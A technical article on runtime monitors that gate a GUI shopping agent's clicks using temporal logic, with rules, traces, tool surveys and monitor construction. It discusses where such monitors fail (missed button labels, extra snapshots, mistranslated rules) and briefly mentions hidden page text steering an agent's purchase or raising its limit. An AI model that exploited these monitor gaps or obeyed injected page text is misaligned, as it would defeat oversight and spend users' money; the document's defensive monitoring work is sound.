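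Translation changes the words but leaves most relations intact. A labeller for German shops needs a list of words for the total and has to match whole words, since "Summe" also occurs inside "Zwischensumme" (subtotal). Arabic layouts run from right to left, so the amount is likely to be on the left of its label. It is safest to keep a separate set of definitions for each language and return unknown for languages without one.

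### Referring to elements that have no fixed name

The definitions so far refer to "a price" or "a panel" without saying which one. Logic does this with quantifiers: ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". On a screen they range over the elements of the current screen state. The total can then be defined as follows:

total(a) = ∃p ∃l. (summary(p) ∧ inPanel(l, p) ∧ inPanel(a, p) ∧ text(l) = "Total" ∧ price(a) ∧ sameRow(a, l) ∧ rightOf(a, l))

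In words, a is the total if it is a price in an order summary that also contains the label "Total", on the same row as the label and to its right. The condition on the panel excludes the advert and the dialog. The button's condition is shorter:

*clear* = ∃b. (orderButton(b) ∧ ¬∃c. coveredBy(b, c))

"Every total on the page is at most £40" is true of a page with no total, and "some total is at most £40" is true of a page that shows totals of £36 and £42. The value of *tot* is therefore unknown unless exactly one element satisfies total(a).

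Researchers in automated driving developed temporal logics with quantifiers over objects because the number of cars and pedestrians in a camera's view changes. *PerceMon* (Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021) explains that ordinary logics for monitoring signals can give a variable to each property of a fixed number of objects, but cannot handle arbitrarily many objects per frame. Timed Quality Temporal Logic (TQTL) adds quantifiers over the objects in a frame and functions that return an object's class and the detector's confidence in it. A rule can then require, for example, that no object's class changes from cyclist to pedestrian.

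TQTL has no terms for geometry. Two extensions supply them, and both treat a bounding box as a set of points. PerceMon, an online monitor, uses Spatio-Temporal Quality Logic (STQL). Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues (2022), in *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles*, define the closely related Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic (STPL). In either logic a rule can form the union, intersection or complement of boxes, test whether the result is empty, and compare areas. For instance, this formula holds if element c overlaps at least a tenth of button b:

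Area(BB(b) ⊓ BB(c)) ≥ 0.1 × Area(BB(b))

BB(b) is the bounding box of b, and ⊓ is the intersection. Both logics can also measure distances between the edges or centres of boxes, which is enough to define rightOf and sameRow.

STPL also has temporal operators that return regions instead of truth values. Its spatial "always" intersects an object's boxes over a period to give the area the object occupied throughout. On a screen, this could show which part of a panel a dialog covered the whole time.

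### Freezing a moment for later comparison

Suppose the total was £36 in one snapshot and is £42 in the next, where the agent proposes the order click. If the user set no limit, *tot* is no help, because it compares a total with a fixed number. The rule has to compare two screens, and for this TQTL and its extensions provide a freeze operator. In STPL, the prefix ∃a@x means "there is an element a on the current screen; store this moment as x, and remember a as it is now". The rule can then read:

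G(*order* → ∃a@x. (total(a) ∧ Y ∃b. (total(b) ∧ amount(b) = amount(a))))

At the order click, a becomes the element that shows £42, and the monitor freezes it. The operator Y then moves the evaluation back one snapshot, where b ranges over the older elements, including the total of £36. Since a is frozen, amount(a) is still £42, so the two amounts differ and the rule is broken. Without @x, the monitor would look up a's properties in the older snapshot, so the rule would no longer compare amounts from two different snapshots. The functions amount and total are not part of STPL, but its software accepts user-defined functions.

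A formula can also measure elapsed time from the stored moment. In one driving requirement from Hekmatnejad and colleagues, a newly detected object must receive a class within one second and keep that class until the object disappears.

Balakrishnan and colleagues use the freeze operator to check for implausible jumps. In one of their two worked rules, an object's box must overlap its box in the previous frame by at least 30% of its area. The printed formula contains a mistake that people writing screen rules are also likely to make. It requires that there is an object in the other frame such that, *if* it is the same object, the boxes overlap. Any different object satisfies this because the "if" part is false. The formula needs "and" in place of "if", or "for every" in place of "there is". A newly appeared object breaks the rule with "and" but passes with "for every", the form used in a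 comparable rule by Hekmatnejad and colleagues.

### Following an element from one screen to the next

A rule that refers to the same object at two moments needs a way to recognise it. The driving logics assume that a tracking program has given each object a lasting identifier. A web page may also supply identifiers, but the site can replace an element with an identical-looking one whenever it redraws the page. Pixels contain no identifiers.

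For cases without reliable identifiers, Hekmatnejad and colleagues suggest treating two detections as the same object if their boxes intersect and their classes agree. This requires frames close enough together that an object still overlaps its old box in the next frame. Their sample frames are 0.04 seconds apart, but an agent's screenshots may be several seconds apart, and the page can scroll in between. A 300-pixel scroll moves the order button from 618–662 to 318–362, where it no longer overlaps its old box. The method can also match different elements, such as a checkout's "Continue" button and a "Place order" button that occupies the same rectangle on the next page.

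An element's text and neighbours are better evidence of its identity than its position. Two elements probably correspond if they have the same type, the same text and the same kind of panel around them. If a basket has several "Remove" buttons, the labeller can distinguish them by the product name on the same row. If more than one candidate remains, the labeller should return unknown.

### What carries over from driving

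A parsed screen has much the same form as a frame of driving data, so a monitor can use quantifiers, area comparisons and the freeze operator almost unchanged, but it can't assume that objects move smoothly. Most screen rules also depend on text, which driving rules rarely use. Hekmatnejad and colleagues had to add a special function to express when one car hides another, and a screen monitor needs a similar addition for the stacking order. PerceMon's rules covered only the perception system's output, and its developers left control inputs to future work, but rules for a GUI agent have to include the proposed click from the start.

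The driving work suggests that layout rules can check the labeller as well as block clicks. In PerceMon's other worked rule, an object that the detector reports with confidence above 0.8, away from the edges of the image, must also have been in the previous frame with confidence above 0.7. Similarly, if a total appears or disappears between two readings of a page where nothing has happened, the labeller may have made a mistake. These checks don't need correct answers to compare against. Hekmatnejad and colleagues used one STPL rule to find inconsistent labels for heavily hidden objects in 17 of the 21 recordings in a public driving dataset, which people had presumably relied on as correct.

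There is less evidence about how well these monitors catch failures in operation. Balakrishnan and colleagues ran PerceMon in a driving simulator, with a cyclist crossing a dark road and a partly hidden pedestrian stepping out. They reported how long the checks took but not how many errors the monitor found.

### The cost of checking

Each nested quantifier multiplies the work. With n elements on the screen and k nested variables, a simple monitor may have to try nᵏ combinations. PerceMon took an average of 0.63 milliseconds per frame for its overlap rule with ten objects and two variables. Hekmatnejad and colleagues timed a harder rule with three variables on recordings of 25 frames:

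| Most objects in a frame | Time for 25 frames |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.06 seconds |
| 10 | 0.44 seconds |
| 20 | 2.4 seconds |
| 40 | 20 seconds |

In theory, doubling the number of objects multiplies the time by up to eight, and the measurements roughly agree. Desktop screens in the TargetFinder study averaged about 73 elements. At the same rate of growth, 25 screens of that size would take around two minutes, though this is a rough extrapolation from an old laptop and a rule written for driving.

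A screen monitor can avoid most of this computation by first narrowing the candidates for each variable. The definition of total(a) has three variables, so a page with 73 elements gives 389,017 combinations. But if the page has one order summary, one label with the exact text "Total" and six prices, the monitor has to test only six combinations.

The freeze operator also makes rules slower to check. Checking STPL rules is PSPACE-hard in general, so no known method stays fast on every rule as rules get longer. Hekmatnejad and colleagues identify a class of rules for which checking time grows much more slowly with the length of the recording. In these rules, nothing frozen at one moment may be used inside a second freeze. The rule above that compares two totals meets this condition because it freezes only once.

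Memory is easy to limit when a rule looks back a fixed distance. PerceMon keeps only as many frames as its rule requires, and the overlap rule requires the current frame and one other. The second kettle rule has no fixed distance, since the correct summary may have appeared at any earlier point in the task.

### Layout policies for whole apps

Companies and regulators publish rules about what interfaces may look like. *Checking Conformance of Applications against GUI Policies* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2021) expresses some of these rules in a formal language called Vesper and introduces Venus, a tool that checks Android apps against them. Vesper has quantifiers and two main kinds of relation. Spatial relations cover size, transparency and containment. Behavioural relations describe what an element does, such as opening a browser when tapped.

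One of the apps they examined, Super Cleaner, shows why both kinds are needed. It had a transparent background that opened an untrusted website when a user tapped what looked like empty space. The Vesper policy identifies the background by its place in the layout and then forbids it to open an advert:

transparent(bg) → ¬popAd(bg)

Venus finds such violations by analysing the app's code without running it, so it can determine beforehand what a tap would do. A monitor for a GUI agent usually has no code to analyse, so it misses elements with no visible trace. However, Venus works from an approximation of the app and takes an average of 458 seconds per app, which is far too slow to run before each click.

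Zhang and colleagues ran Venus on 2,361 apps, and it reported 2,126 violations in 1,008 of them. They manually inspected 50 of the popular Google Play apps with reported violations and confirmed 174 of 195 reports, including 11 previously unknown cases of advertising fraud. Among 773 apps that Google's tools had already flagged as suspicious, Venus found 86.8% of the fraudulent apps, and 94.7% of the apps it identified as fraudulent were in fact fraudulent. Most of the false alarms came from imprecise code analysis, and the rules themselves seem to have worked well.

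Formalising the policies was a bigger obstacle. Zhang and colleagues began with 49 policies, taken from Google's advertising and design guidelines and from European data protection law. They judged 25 too vague to formalise, including a rule that adverts must not look like navigation features. Vesper could express 17 of the remaining 24. It could not express the other seven, in some cases because they required temporal logic.

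## Writing rules about order and time

Some of the app policies that Vesper could not express needed temporal logic, and two of the three kettle rules need it too. Five patterns should cover most such rules. The formulas below use four new propositions: *save* (the proposed action ticks "Save my card"), *approve* (the user has just approved the purchase, in a dialog outside the shop's page), *sent* (the gate let this position's action through) and *receipt* (the shop shows a receipt).

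| Pattern | Formula | Meaning for the kettle |
|---|---|---|
| Never | G ¬*save* | The agent never ticks "Save my card" |
| Only after | G(*order* → O *approve*) | The agent orders only after the user has approved the purchase |
| Not again | G(*order* → ¬Y O (*order* ∧ *sent*)) | The agent doesn't order a second time |
| Only if still valid | G(*order* → (¬*edit* S (*tot* ∧ *addr* ∧ ¬*edit*))) | Nothing has changed the order since the right total and address appeared |
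| Within a time limit | G(*order* → O≤60 (*tot* ∧ *addr*)) | The right total and address appeared in the last 60 seconds |

A "never" rule needs no memory. Rule 1 has this form too, since G(*order* → *clear*) means the same as G ¬(*order* ∧ ¬*clear*).

An "only after" rule can also use future operators. *Quickstrom* (O'Connor and Wickström, 2022) uses *LogIn* R ¬*SecretPage* to require that a user log in before seeing a secret page. R ("release") requires its right side to hold up to and including the first position where its left side holds, or forever if the left side never holds. The login therefore has to come at an earlier position than the secret page, whereas O also accepts the present one. On a short checkout page that shows the total and the button together, whether the gate allows the click can depend on which operator the rule uses.

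An approval under "only after" never expires. If the user approves a £36 kettle and the agent then switches to express delivery, O *approve* is still true. Rules about payments therefore usually need the "still valid" pattern.

The "not again" rule includes *sent* so that a blocked click doesn't count as the one permitted order. *sent* has no value yet at the present position, but the rule doesn't need one because Y restricts the search to earlier positions. The rule also blocks a legitimate second attempt after the bank declines the card. An exception for a "payment declined" message would be risky, because a message left over from the first attempt could lead the monitor to allow a double purchase. It is probably simpler to ask the user.

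For a time limit, the monitor has to store a clock time with each position. The limit can also apply to the future:

G((*order* ∧ *sent*) → F≤30 *receipt*)

A rule can require a receipt within 30 seconds of an order. The time limit turns a liveness property into a safety property, because the monitor can detect a violation once 30 seconds have passed. The gate can't take the order back by then, so the rule works only as an alarm. The monitor also needs a timer, because the deadline may pass without any change on the screen.

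A time limit doesn't replace the check for changes, since an agent can select express delivery two seconds after the right total appears.

### The missing condition in rule 2

Rule 2 allows an order only if the right total and address have appeared since the last change. A natural first draft is:

G(*order* → (¬*edit* S (*tot* ∧ *addr*)))

Suppose another shop sells the kettle for £38 and charges £5 for express delivery. When the agent chooses a delivery option on the first page, the shop goes straight to a payment page that doesn't show the total. The last two columns give the value of the condition after the arrow, first as drafted and then with the extra ¬*edit*. The trace continues as if the gate had blocked the first order click.

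| Position | Screen state | Proposed action | Draft | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Delivery page: home address, total £38 | Select express delivery | true | false |
| 2 | Payment page: button, no total | Click "Place order" | true | unknown |
| 3 | The same | Click "Review order" | true | unknown |
| 4 | Review page: home address, total £43 | Select free delivery | false | false |
| 5 | Review page: home address, total £38 | Click "Continue" | true | true |
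| 6 | Payment page: button, no total | Click "Place order" | true | true |

The gate allows the click at position 2 under the draft rule, and the user pays £43. Under the corrected rule, the condition is unknown at that position, so the gate blocks the click. The agent can still buy the kettle at position 6.

The cause is the same as in the first kettle trace: a screen and an action share a position, and "since" misses the change at position 1 because it looks for changes only from position 2. The corrected rule accepts a total only from a screen on which the agent proposes no change:

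G(*order* → (¬*edit* S (*tot* ∧ *addr* ∧ ¬*edit*)))

The draft would be right in a tool that pairs each screen with the action that led to it. Quickstrom does this with a variable called `happened`, which holds the actions and events that came immediately before the current state. Under this pairing, the switch to express delivery would belong to position 2, where "since" would detect it. A testing tool can use this convention because the action has already taken place. A gate has to evaluate the action beforehand, so it pairs the action with the earlier screen. Anyone who copies a formula from one kind of tool to the other should first check which screen each tool pairs with an action.

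Some tools have no past operators. There the corrected rule takes two formulas with "unless", written W here. If *ok* stands for *tot* ∧ *addr* ∧ ¬*edit*, they are:

¬*order* W *ok*

G(*edit* → (¬*order* W *ok*))

The first rule forbids placing the order until there has been a good summary, and the second applies the same ban again after every change to the order. The translation assumes that no single action both changes the order and places it.

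The corrected rule still has a gap. Suppose a discount expires while the agent is typing the card number, and the total rises from £38 to £43. The agent hasn't changed anything, so the condition stays true even if the new total appears on the screen. To close the gap, the author can add a proposition *high*, which is true when the screen shows a total above £40 and false when no total is in view:

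G(*order* → ((¬*edit* ∧ ¬*high*) S (*tot* ∧ *addr* ∧ ¬*edit*)))

Replacing ¬*high* with *tot* would not work, because the condition would become unknown as soon as the total scrolled out of view. The stronger rule still can't detect an increase that never appears on any screen.

### Tools that check temporal rules on live interfaces

Several tools already check running websites against temporal-logic rules. They test the interface for bugs and do not restrain agents. Each tool generates the clicks or keystrokes itself, largely at random, and reports any rule the website breaks.

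Quickstrom is the earliest of the three tools described here. A tester describes how an application should behave in general, and Quickstrom tries hundreds of random interactions in search of a counterexample. The tester writes the description in Specstrom, a small language that looks like JavaScript and uses CSS selectors, which are patterns for finding elements, to read facts from the page. Every Specstrom program is certain to finish, so Quickstrom can easily work out in advance which elements a rule depends on and watch only those. A labeller could save work by doing the same.

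Quickstrom's logic, QuickLTL, deals with tests that stop at an arbitrary moment. Take the rule that a menu must never stay disabled forever. If the menu switches on and off and the test happens to end while it is off, a simple checker reports a fault that isn't there. In QuickLTL the tester adds minimum lengths:

G₁₀₀ F₅ *menuEnabled*

The tool must now check at least 100 states, and for each one examine at least five states before concluding that the menu stays disabled. This is less useful for a gate, because the kettle rules depend only on the trace so far.

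O'Connor and Wickström tested Quickstrom on TodoMVC, a collection of to-do list applications built by different developers to the same specification, and found faults in 20 of 43 implementations. (Wickström later wrote, when announcing a successor to Quickstrom, that more than half had faults, which is slightly too high.) Some faults were obvious, such as missing checkboxes, but others took an unlikely sequence of steps to reveal. In one application, if a user edited an item, erased its text and pressed Enter, the item seemed to disappear but came back after a click on "Toggle all". With the default minimum of 100 states, testing a fault-free implementation took about 42 seconds.

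A gate could also use Quickstrom's protection against acting on an outdated state. A page can change while the checker is choosing its next action, so each request includes the number of states the checker has seen. If the page has produced another state in the meantime, the program that performs the actions ignores the request.

O'Connor and Wickström point out that LTL describes one trace at a time, so it can't express rules about how information flows. For example, it can't express the rule that hidden instructions on a page must not influence which kettle a GUI agent buys. Testing that rule would require comparing runs with and without the instructions.

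*There and Back Again* (Wickström, 2026) introduces Bombadil, the successor to Quickstrom that Wickström is building at the testing company Antithesis. He calls Quickstrom's two specification languages, Specstrom and an earlier one, "huge obstacles to adoption", so Bombadil's rules are written in TypeScript or JavaScript, which web developers already know. One sample rule requires every error message to disappear within five seconds. Antithesis' *bombadil manual* describes operators for "always", "next" and "eventually" but none for the past, although a rule can look up the value something had at an earlier time. Bombadil may expand beyond web pages, as *The Bombadil Terminal Experiment* (Wickström, 2026) describes a first version for text-based terminal programs.

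Ge, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *A11yLTLNav*, extended Bombadil to find problems that blind and low-vision people meet when they navigate websites by keyboard and screen reader. Two of its rules concern modal dialogs, which block the rest of the page while they are open:

G(*openModal*(d) → X *focusInside*(d))

G(*escapeClosesModal*(d, v) → X(*focus* = v))

One rule requires keyboard focus to move into a dialog when it opens. A second requires focus to return to the button that opened the dialog when the user closes it with Escape. An ordinary accessibility checker that inspects one page state can't test either rule. To check the second, the monitor has to keep a record of which button opened the dialog, even if the user has moved through several fields since.

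Ge and colleagues ran A11yLTLNav on 31 websites and confirmed 274 of its 309 reports (88.7%). In two further runs, the confirmed share was 85.9% and 86.0%. For comparison, they built a checker in which an AI agent attempts tasks and a language model reviews the record. Of its 276 reports, 158 were correct (57.2%). It took over nine hours per site, versus about 30 minutes for A11yLTLNav. Some of the language model's errors came from misreading the page's state, such as mistaking one item in a list of sizes for the selected size.

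These results are encouraging for explicit rules, but the websites were local copies of real ones, generated by a coding agent, and real shops may be messier. The tool's own developers also judged which reports were correct.

Ge and colleagues could turn only 22 of their 36 categories of failure into rules. They believe that LTL could express the other 14, but the browser doesn't supply all the facts that the propositions need. Some examples:

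| Failure | What the browser does not show |
|---|---|
| The response to a click appears in an unexpected part of the page | Which part of the page should respond |
| No sign of whether an operation is still running | When the operation starts and ends |
| A control has different names in different reading modes | What the screen reader announces |
| A description leaves out what the user needs | What the user's task requires |
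| A control is no longer where it was on an earlier visit | Where it was on that visit |

A monitor for a GUI agent has similar limits. It may correctly read the name of every product in the basket and still be unable to determine which kettle the user would have wanted.

Many of A11yLTLNav's rules specify how the page must respond to a user's action, so a violation shows only after the action. With the kettle rules, the monitor can decide before the click. The test results therefore show that programs can check temporal rules on web pages with few false reports, but they don't show how many bad purchases a gate would prevent.

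### "Next" and the snapshot rate

The formula G((*order* ∧ *sent*) → X *receipt*) requires a receipt at the next position after an order is sent. This works if the monitor takes one snapshot after each action, once the page has settled. If the monitor instead captures the screen 30 times a second, the next position comes 33 milliseconds later, when the checkout page is still showing, and the rule fails on a valid purchase.

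The operator Y can cause a more dangerous error, in which an extra snapshot makes the monitor miss a violation. The earlier layout rule compared the total at the order click with the total one snapshot before, and blocked the click because the total had changed from £36 to £42. If the monitor takes one more snapshot just before the click, both snapshots show £42 and the gate allows the order.

A rule is stutter-invariant if repeating a position doesn't change its value. Formulas that use G, F, U, O and S, without X or Y, have this property. But an extra snapshot is not an exact repeat, because it comes without a proposed action, and this difference can affect the corrected rule 2. Suppose the monitor captures the page after the agent selects express delivery but before the total updates. That position shows £38 with *edit* false, so the rule accepts the outdated total and the gate later allows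 the order at £43. After a change, the monitor should therefore wait until the page has settled before adding a snapshot to the trace. Extra snapshots don't affect "Not again", even though it contains Y, because the O after the Y covers every earlier position and each proposed action occupies only one.

Bombadil controls when it captures the page, so a rule's author can't rely on "next" meaning a particular moment. An example rule from Antithesis checks that a counter changes only by one. It allows the counter to rise by one, fall by one or stay the same, and allowing it to stay the same makes extra captures harmless. But if the counter rises twice between two captures, the rule reports a fault in a page that works correctly.

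Ge and colleagues instead define "next" as the next relevant state after the action. When a keystroke triggers a rule, their monitor stores the facts it will need, waits for the page to settle and then checks the outcome. A GUI monitor could do the same, or its author could replace X with a time limit, as in the receipt rule with F≤30.

### Rules that hold because nothing triggers them

A rule of the form G(*order* → …) is true of any trace in which *order* never holds, which logicians call vacuous satisfaction. This is often the right result, for example when an agent finds no kettle under £40 and stops. But if the shop's button reads "Pay now" and the labeller recognises only "Place order", *order* is false at every position, and the agent could buy five kettles without breaking any of the three rules.

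Tests of the formula alone won't reveal this, because the fault lies in how the formula connects to the screen. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* lists the usual tests, including whether any trace can satisfy the formula and whether any trace can violate it. The kettle rules pass both of these tests.

wal.sh's *Bombadil for SPAs*, a practitioner's notes on a personal website, describes a test on 33 old sign-up forms, rebuilt with planted faults such as an error message beside the wrong field. Bombadil's default rules caught none of the 30 faults, while four rules written for forms caught 19. Once the tool knew how to fill in a form correctly, the same four rules caught 26, only because it reached more of the website. The remaining four faults could not occur on those forms. The notes recommend counting how often each rule's trigger holds and treating a count of zero as a failed test.

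A live monitor can't treat every zero as a failure, because many tasks involve no purchase. It can compare the count with other evidence instead:

G(*receipt* → O(*order* ∧ *sent*))

If a receipt appears and the monitor has recorded no order click, the labeller has probably missed one. A warning at that point is too late to stop that purchase, but it can stop the next. An old receipt in the user's account would set off a false alarm, so *receipt* should require a new order number. The labeller can also miss other propositions. If it never reports *edit* as true, the corrected rule 2 requires only that the right total and address have appeared at some time.

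### Who writes the rules

The operator, the company or person who runs the agent, can write one set of rules for every task. An expert can then review the rules and test them on many websites before any user depends on them. But the operator doesn't know, for example, that a particular user wants to spend at most £40. Alternatively, a language model can translate each instruction into formulas before the task starts, as VeriSafe Agent does on phones. The model can cover conditions that the operator didn't foresee, such as a kettle that must arrive before Friday, but a formula may take effect without anyone trained in logic seeing it first.

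Experts make mistakes with LTL too. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began the study in *Little Tricky Logic* after two of them attended a research talk whose introduction to LTL contained an error that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. Over two years, they surveyed students and 29 researchers who had used LTL before. Both groups made similar errors, most often when translating from English into LTL, which is what writing a rule requires.

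Requirements written in English are often incomplete. The TodoMVC description is fairly precise technical prose, yet O'Connor and Wickström found it "rife with ambiguity" when they turned it into about 300 lines of Specstrom. It covers which items to show when the user changes the filter, but not whether half-typed text should survive. "At most £40" is also ambiguous, because the user may or may not mean to include delivery. The kettle rules assume the limit includes delivery.

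Language models usually produce a well-formed formula, but its meaning is often wrong. The system in *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) wrote valid LTL in 93.7% of cases but matched the intended meaning in only 27.8%. The general models in the same test, which dated from 2024, did worse; Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for instance, reached 15.4% when given five examples. *LTLGuard* (2026) raised the share of valid formulas from a small model, Mistral-7B, from 10.0% to 92.8% by restricting its output to correct grammar and showing it relevant examples, but only 38.5% of its formulas had the right meaning. Current frontier models may do much better, but these results suggest that a formula shouldn't be trusted just because it looks right.

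Choosing the right temporal operators may be easier than connecting each proposition to the right object in a given system. *GinSign* (2025) reports that some earlier translators chose the right structure of operators in 95% to 100% of cases. On a stricter test that also required connecting propositions to objects, one of them, Lang2LTL, scored 73.6% for traffic lights, 59.0% for search and rescue and 38.8% for a warehouse. Longer rules are also harder to translate. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) found that, on a benchmark of 897 formulas, models succeeded less often as the temporal operators became more deeply nested.

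A sensible compromise is for the operator to write templates and the model to fill in the blanks. Ge and colleagues suggest something similar for future accessibility checkers. In the kettle example, the operator would write the corrected rule 2 once, and the model would extract only the £40 limit and the address. The user could confirm both in a short form and specify whether the limit includes delivery. The model should work only from the user's words and finish before the agent opens any page, so that text on a website can't raise the limit to £400.

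If the model also writes whole formulas, the monitor should enforce them in addition to the operator's rules. A bad translation may then block a legitimate order or fail to add a protection, but it can't remove one the operator has set.

### Checking a translation

Researchers usually judge a translation by whether it is logically equivalent to an expert's formula. A new instruction has no such formula. Even when one exists, the two formulas may use different names for the same fact, so *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026), which covers a related logic for groups of agents, uses a language model as the judge. That may be good enough to score a benchmark, but checking a payment rule this way would mean relying on another model's judgment.

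Automatic tests of the formula catch only crude errors. In *NeuroNL2LTL*, 86.2% of outputs were valid, satisfiable and not trivially true, the properties these tests check. Only 27.8% had the right meaning, so more than half passed every test and were still wrong.

A model can also explain the formula in plain language for a person to review, as in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026). This helps catch obvious mistakes, such as a rule about the wrong button. It would probably not have caught the error in the first draft of rule 2, because a fair explanation of that draft, "the agent may order only if the right total and address have appeared and it has not changed the order since", matches what the author meant.

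Example traces work better for errors of this kind. The draft and the corrected rule differ on a trace of only two positions, in which the agent selects express delivery on a screen that shows £38, then clicks "Place order" on a page without a total. A program that compares two formulas can find such a trace. The user only has to decide whether the agent should be allowed to place that order, which requires no knowledge of logic. The program should determine whether each formula permits the trace, because Greenman and colleagues found that people also make mistakes when they judge whether a trace satisfies a formula.

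When a rule fails in a test, the person who wrote it also needs to know why. Wickström (2025), in *Computer Says No*, complains that a checker typically returns "false", perhaps with a trace, and leaves the rule's writer to compare the trace with the specification by eye. A more useful message for position 2 would be: "Order blocked. The agent selected express delivery at position 1, and no total has appeared since."

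## Building the monitor from the rules

The kettle rules depend on very little of the trace. A monitor that keeps only that part is shorter and easier to check than one that stores the whole trace and evaluates every formula from the beginning before each click, though the latter might be fast enough for a task of a few hundred positions. The shorter monitor can update a few stored bits by a recurrence, follow the states of a finite automaton, or rewrite the formula after each position. The recurrence comes first because all three kettle rules are about the past, the only kind of rule it works for.

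### One stored bit for rule 2

The corrected rule 2 allows an order only if ¬*edit* S (*tot* ∧ *addr* ∧ ¬*edit*) holds. Let *s* stand for the value of this condition. By the equation for "since", *s* is true if the part after S holds now, or if the agent proposes no edit now and *s* was true one position ago. Both cases require ¬*edit*, so the equation becomes:

*s* = ¬*edit* ∧ ((*tot* ∧ *addr*) ∨ previous *s*)

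The monitor starts with *s* false because no correct summary has appeared yet. At each position, it computes the new *s* and overwrites the old one, so it stores only this one bit.

Suppose a shop sells the kettle for £36 with free delivery, charges £7 extra for express, and has one order button beside the summary and another further down the page. For now, a total that is out of view counts as false in the table.

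| Position | Screen state | Proposed action | *edit* | *tot* ∧ *addr* | *s* | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Product page | Click "Add to basket" | true | false | false | allow |
| 2 | Summary: home address, total £36 | Scroll a little | false | true | true | allow |
| 3 | The same summary | Select express delivery | true | true | false | allow |
| 4 | Payment section, summary out of view | Click "Place order" | false | false | false | block |
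| 5 | The same | Scroll up | false | false | false | allow |
| 6 | Summary: home address, total £43 | Cancel express delivery | true | false | false | allow |
| 7 | Summary: home address, total £36 | Click "Place order" | false | true | true | allow |

The edit at position 3 makes *s* false, so the gate blocks the order click at position 4. At position 7 the summary and the button are on the same screen, so the click meets the condition immediately. *s* affects the gate only when the agent proposes an order.

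The stronger rule, which also reacts to a total that rises by itself, needs no extra memory:

*s* = ¬*edit* ∧ ((*tot* ∧ *addr*) ∨ (¬*high* ∧ previous *s*))

### The recurrence for any past-time rule

Havelund and Roşu show in *Synthesizing Monitors for Safety Properties* how to generate such a program from any past-time formula. The generator lists all the subformulas, and the monitor computes the smallest ones first, so it has each value before computing the larger formulas that use it. The monitor stores the values for the present and previous positions in two bit arrays. For m + 1 subformulas and n positions, the running time is proportional to n × m, and the memory is 2(m + 1) bits regardless of the trace's length.

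The monitor needs only one of those bits per temporal operator, because it can recompute "and", "or" and "not" from current values. In their worked example, only three of the nine previous values matter.

The first position has no predecessor, so the monitor needs starting values. Havelund and Roşu assume that the system was always in its first state, so "previously p" has the same value as p there. They chose this for monitors that start while a process is already running. It works badly for the "not again" rule because an order click at the first position would count as its own predecessor. Barringer and colleagues start "previously" and "since" from false, which is better for a gate.

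But false is a safe starting value only for a fact that permits an action. If the monitor crashes after a purchase and restarts with "already ordered" set to false, the agent can buy a second kettle. The monitor should therefore save its bits to disk and reload them when it restarts.

Havelund and Roşu also point out that evaluating the propositions takes far more computation than evaluating the logic. The difference is especially large on a screen, where *tot* may require text recognition. They suggest testing propositions in an order that avoids unnecessary work. For rule 2, the monitor can set *s* to false if the action is an edit, and otherwise keep it true if it was already true. It needs the total and the address only in the remaining case, which occurs at positions 2, 4, 5 and 7 in the run above. The stronger rule saves less work, because the monitor has to check for a high total even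 while *s* is true.

### When a proposition is unknown

Kleene's rules for unknown values fit into the recurrence without any change to the formula:

| *edit* | *tot* ∧ *addr* | New *s* |
|---|---|---|
| true | any value | false |
| false | true | true |
| false | false | the same as the previous *s* |
| false | unknown | true if the previous *s* was true, otherwise unknown |
| unknown | any value | false if *tot* ∧ *addr* and the previous *s* are both false, otherwise unknown |

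With the labeller's actual values, *s* is unknown at positions 4 and 5, where the summary is out of view. The other five values stay the same, and the gate still blocks the click at position 4.

Three values need two bits, but a gate that requires *s* to be true needs only one. It replaces every unknown with the value less favourable to the order, so an unknown *edit* counts as true and an unknown *tot* or *addr* counts as false. The result is true exactly when the three-valued *s* is true, which is why the first table could treat an out-of-view total as false. The second bit is still useful in the log, where it distinguishes a wrong total from one the labeller couldn't read.

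This shortcut works because a true *tot* can only count in favour of the order and a true *edit* can only count against it. A proposition that appears in a formula both with and without "not" may have no value that is always less favourable. Kleene's rules can then also be too cautious. For example, they make *tot* ∨ ¬*tot* unknown when *tot* is unknown, although the formula is true either way. Bollig gives the exact standard, under which the monitor reports true if the formula holds on every execution compatible with its observations. For rule 2, Kleene's rules meet this standard as long as the unknown facts don't depend on one another.

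### Several rules side by side

The program that Havelund and Roşu generate keeps its formulas in a list and evaluates all of them at each new state. For the kettle, rule 1 stores nothing and rule 2 stores *s*. Rule 3 stores a bit *done*, which records that an order click has gone through. One turn of the monitor has four steps:

1. The labeller supplies the propositions for the screen and the proposed action.
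2. The monitor computes the new *s*.
3. If *order* is true, the monitor checks that *clear* and *s* are true and *done* is false.
4. The gate sends or blocks the action, and the monitor sets *done* to true if it sent an order click.

The monitor must update *done* last because *done* depends on *sent*. All three conditions must hold before an order goes through, and the monitor can log every one that failed. The monitor would also need to store one more bit for an approval rule, and the time of the last correct summary for a 60-second limit.

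The blocked click at position 4 adds an order click with *s* false to the trace, which permanently violates G(*order* → *s*) even though no order reached the shop. The gate actually enforces G((*order* ∧ *sent*) → *s*). The recurrence doesn't need to change, because it checks the condition afresh at each order click.

### Compiling a rule into an automaton

A finite automaton has a fixed set of states and a table that gives the next state for each combination of state and letter. Rule 2 needs three states: *closed* when *s* is false, *open* when *s* is true, and *broken* after an order click with *s* false. The rule's four propositions give 16 possible letters, so the table has 48 entries, and the monitor does one lookup at each position.

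No transition leads out of *broken*, so if the automaton entered that state at position 4, it could never allow the order at position 7. The gate therefore has to look up the next state before the automaton enters it. If that state is *broken*, the gate blocks the click and the automaton processes the position as if it contained no order.

Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, construct such a monitor for any LTL formula φ, including formulas about the future. They build one automaton that accepts the infinite traces that satisfy φ and another that accepts those that violate it. In each, they mark the states from which the automaton can still accept some continuation. If the trace so far leads to no marked state in the first automaton, no continuation can satisfy φ and the verdict is false. If it leads to no marked state in the second, no continuation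 can violate φ and the verdict is true. Finally, they make both automata deterministic, combine them and minimize the number of states in the result.

Their example, ¬*spawn* U *init*, forbids a C++ program from starting a thread before it has finished initialising. A rule against ordering before the first correct summary has the same form. The finished monitor has three states, one for each verdict.

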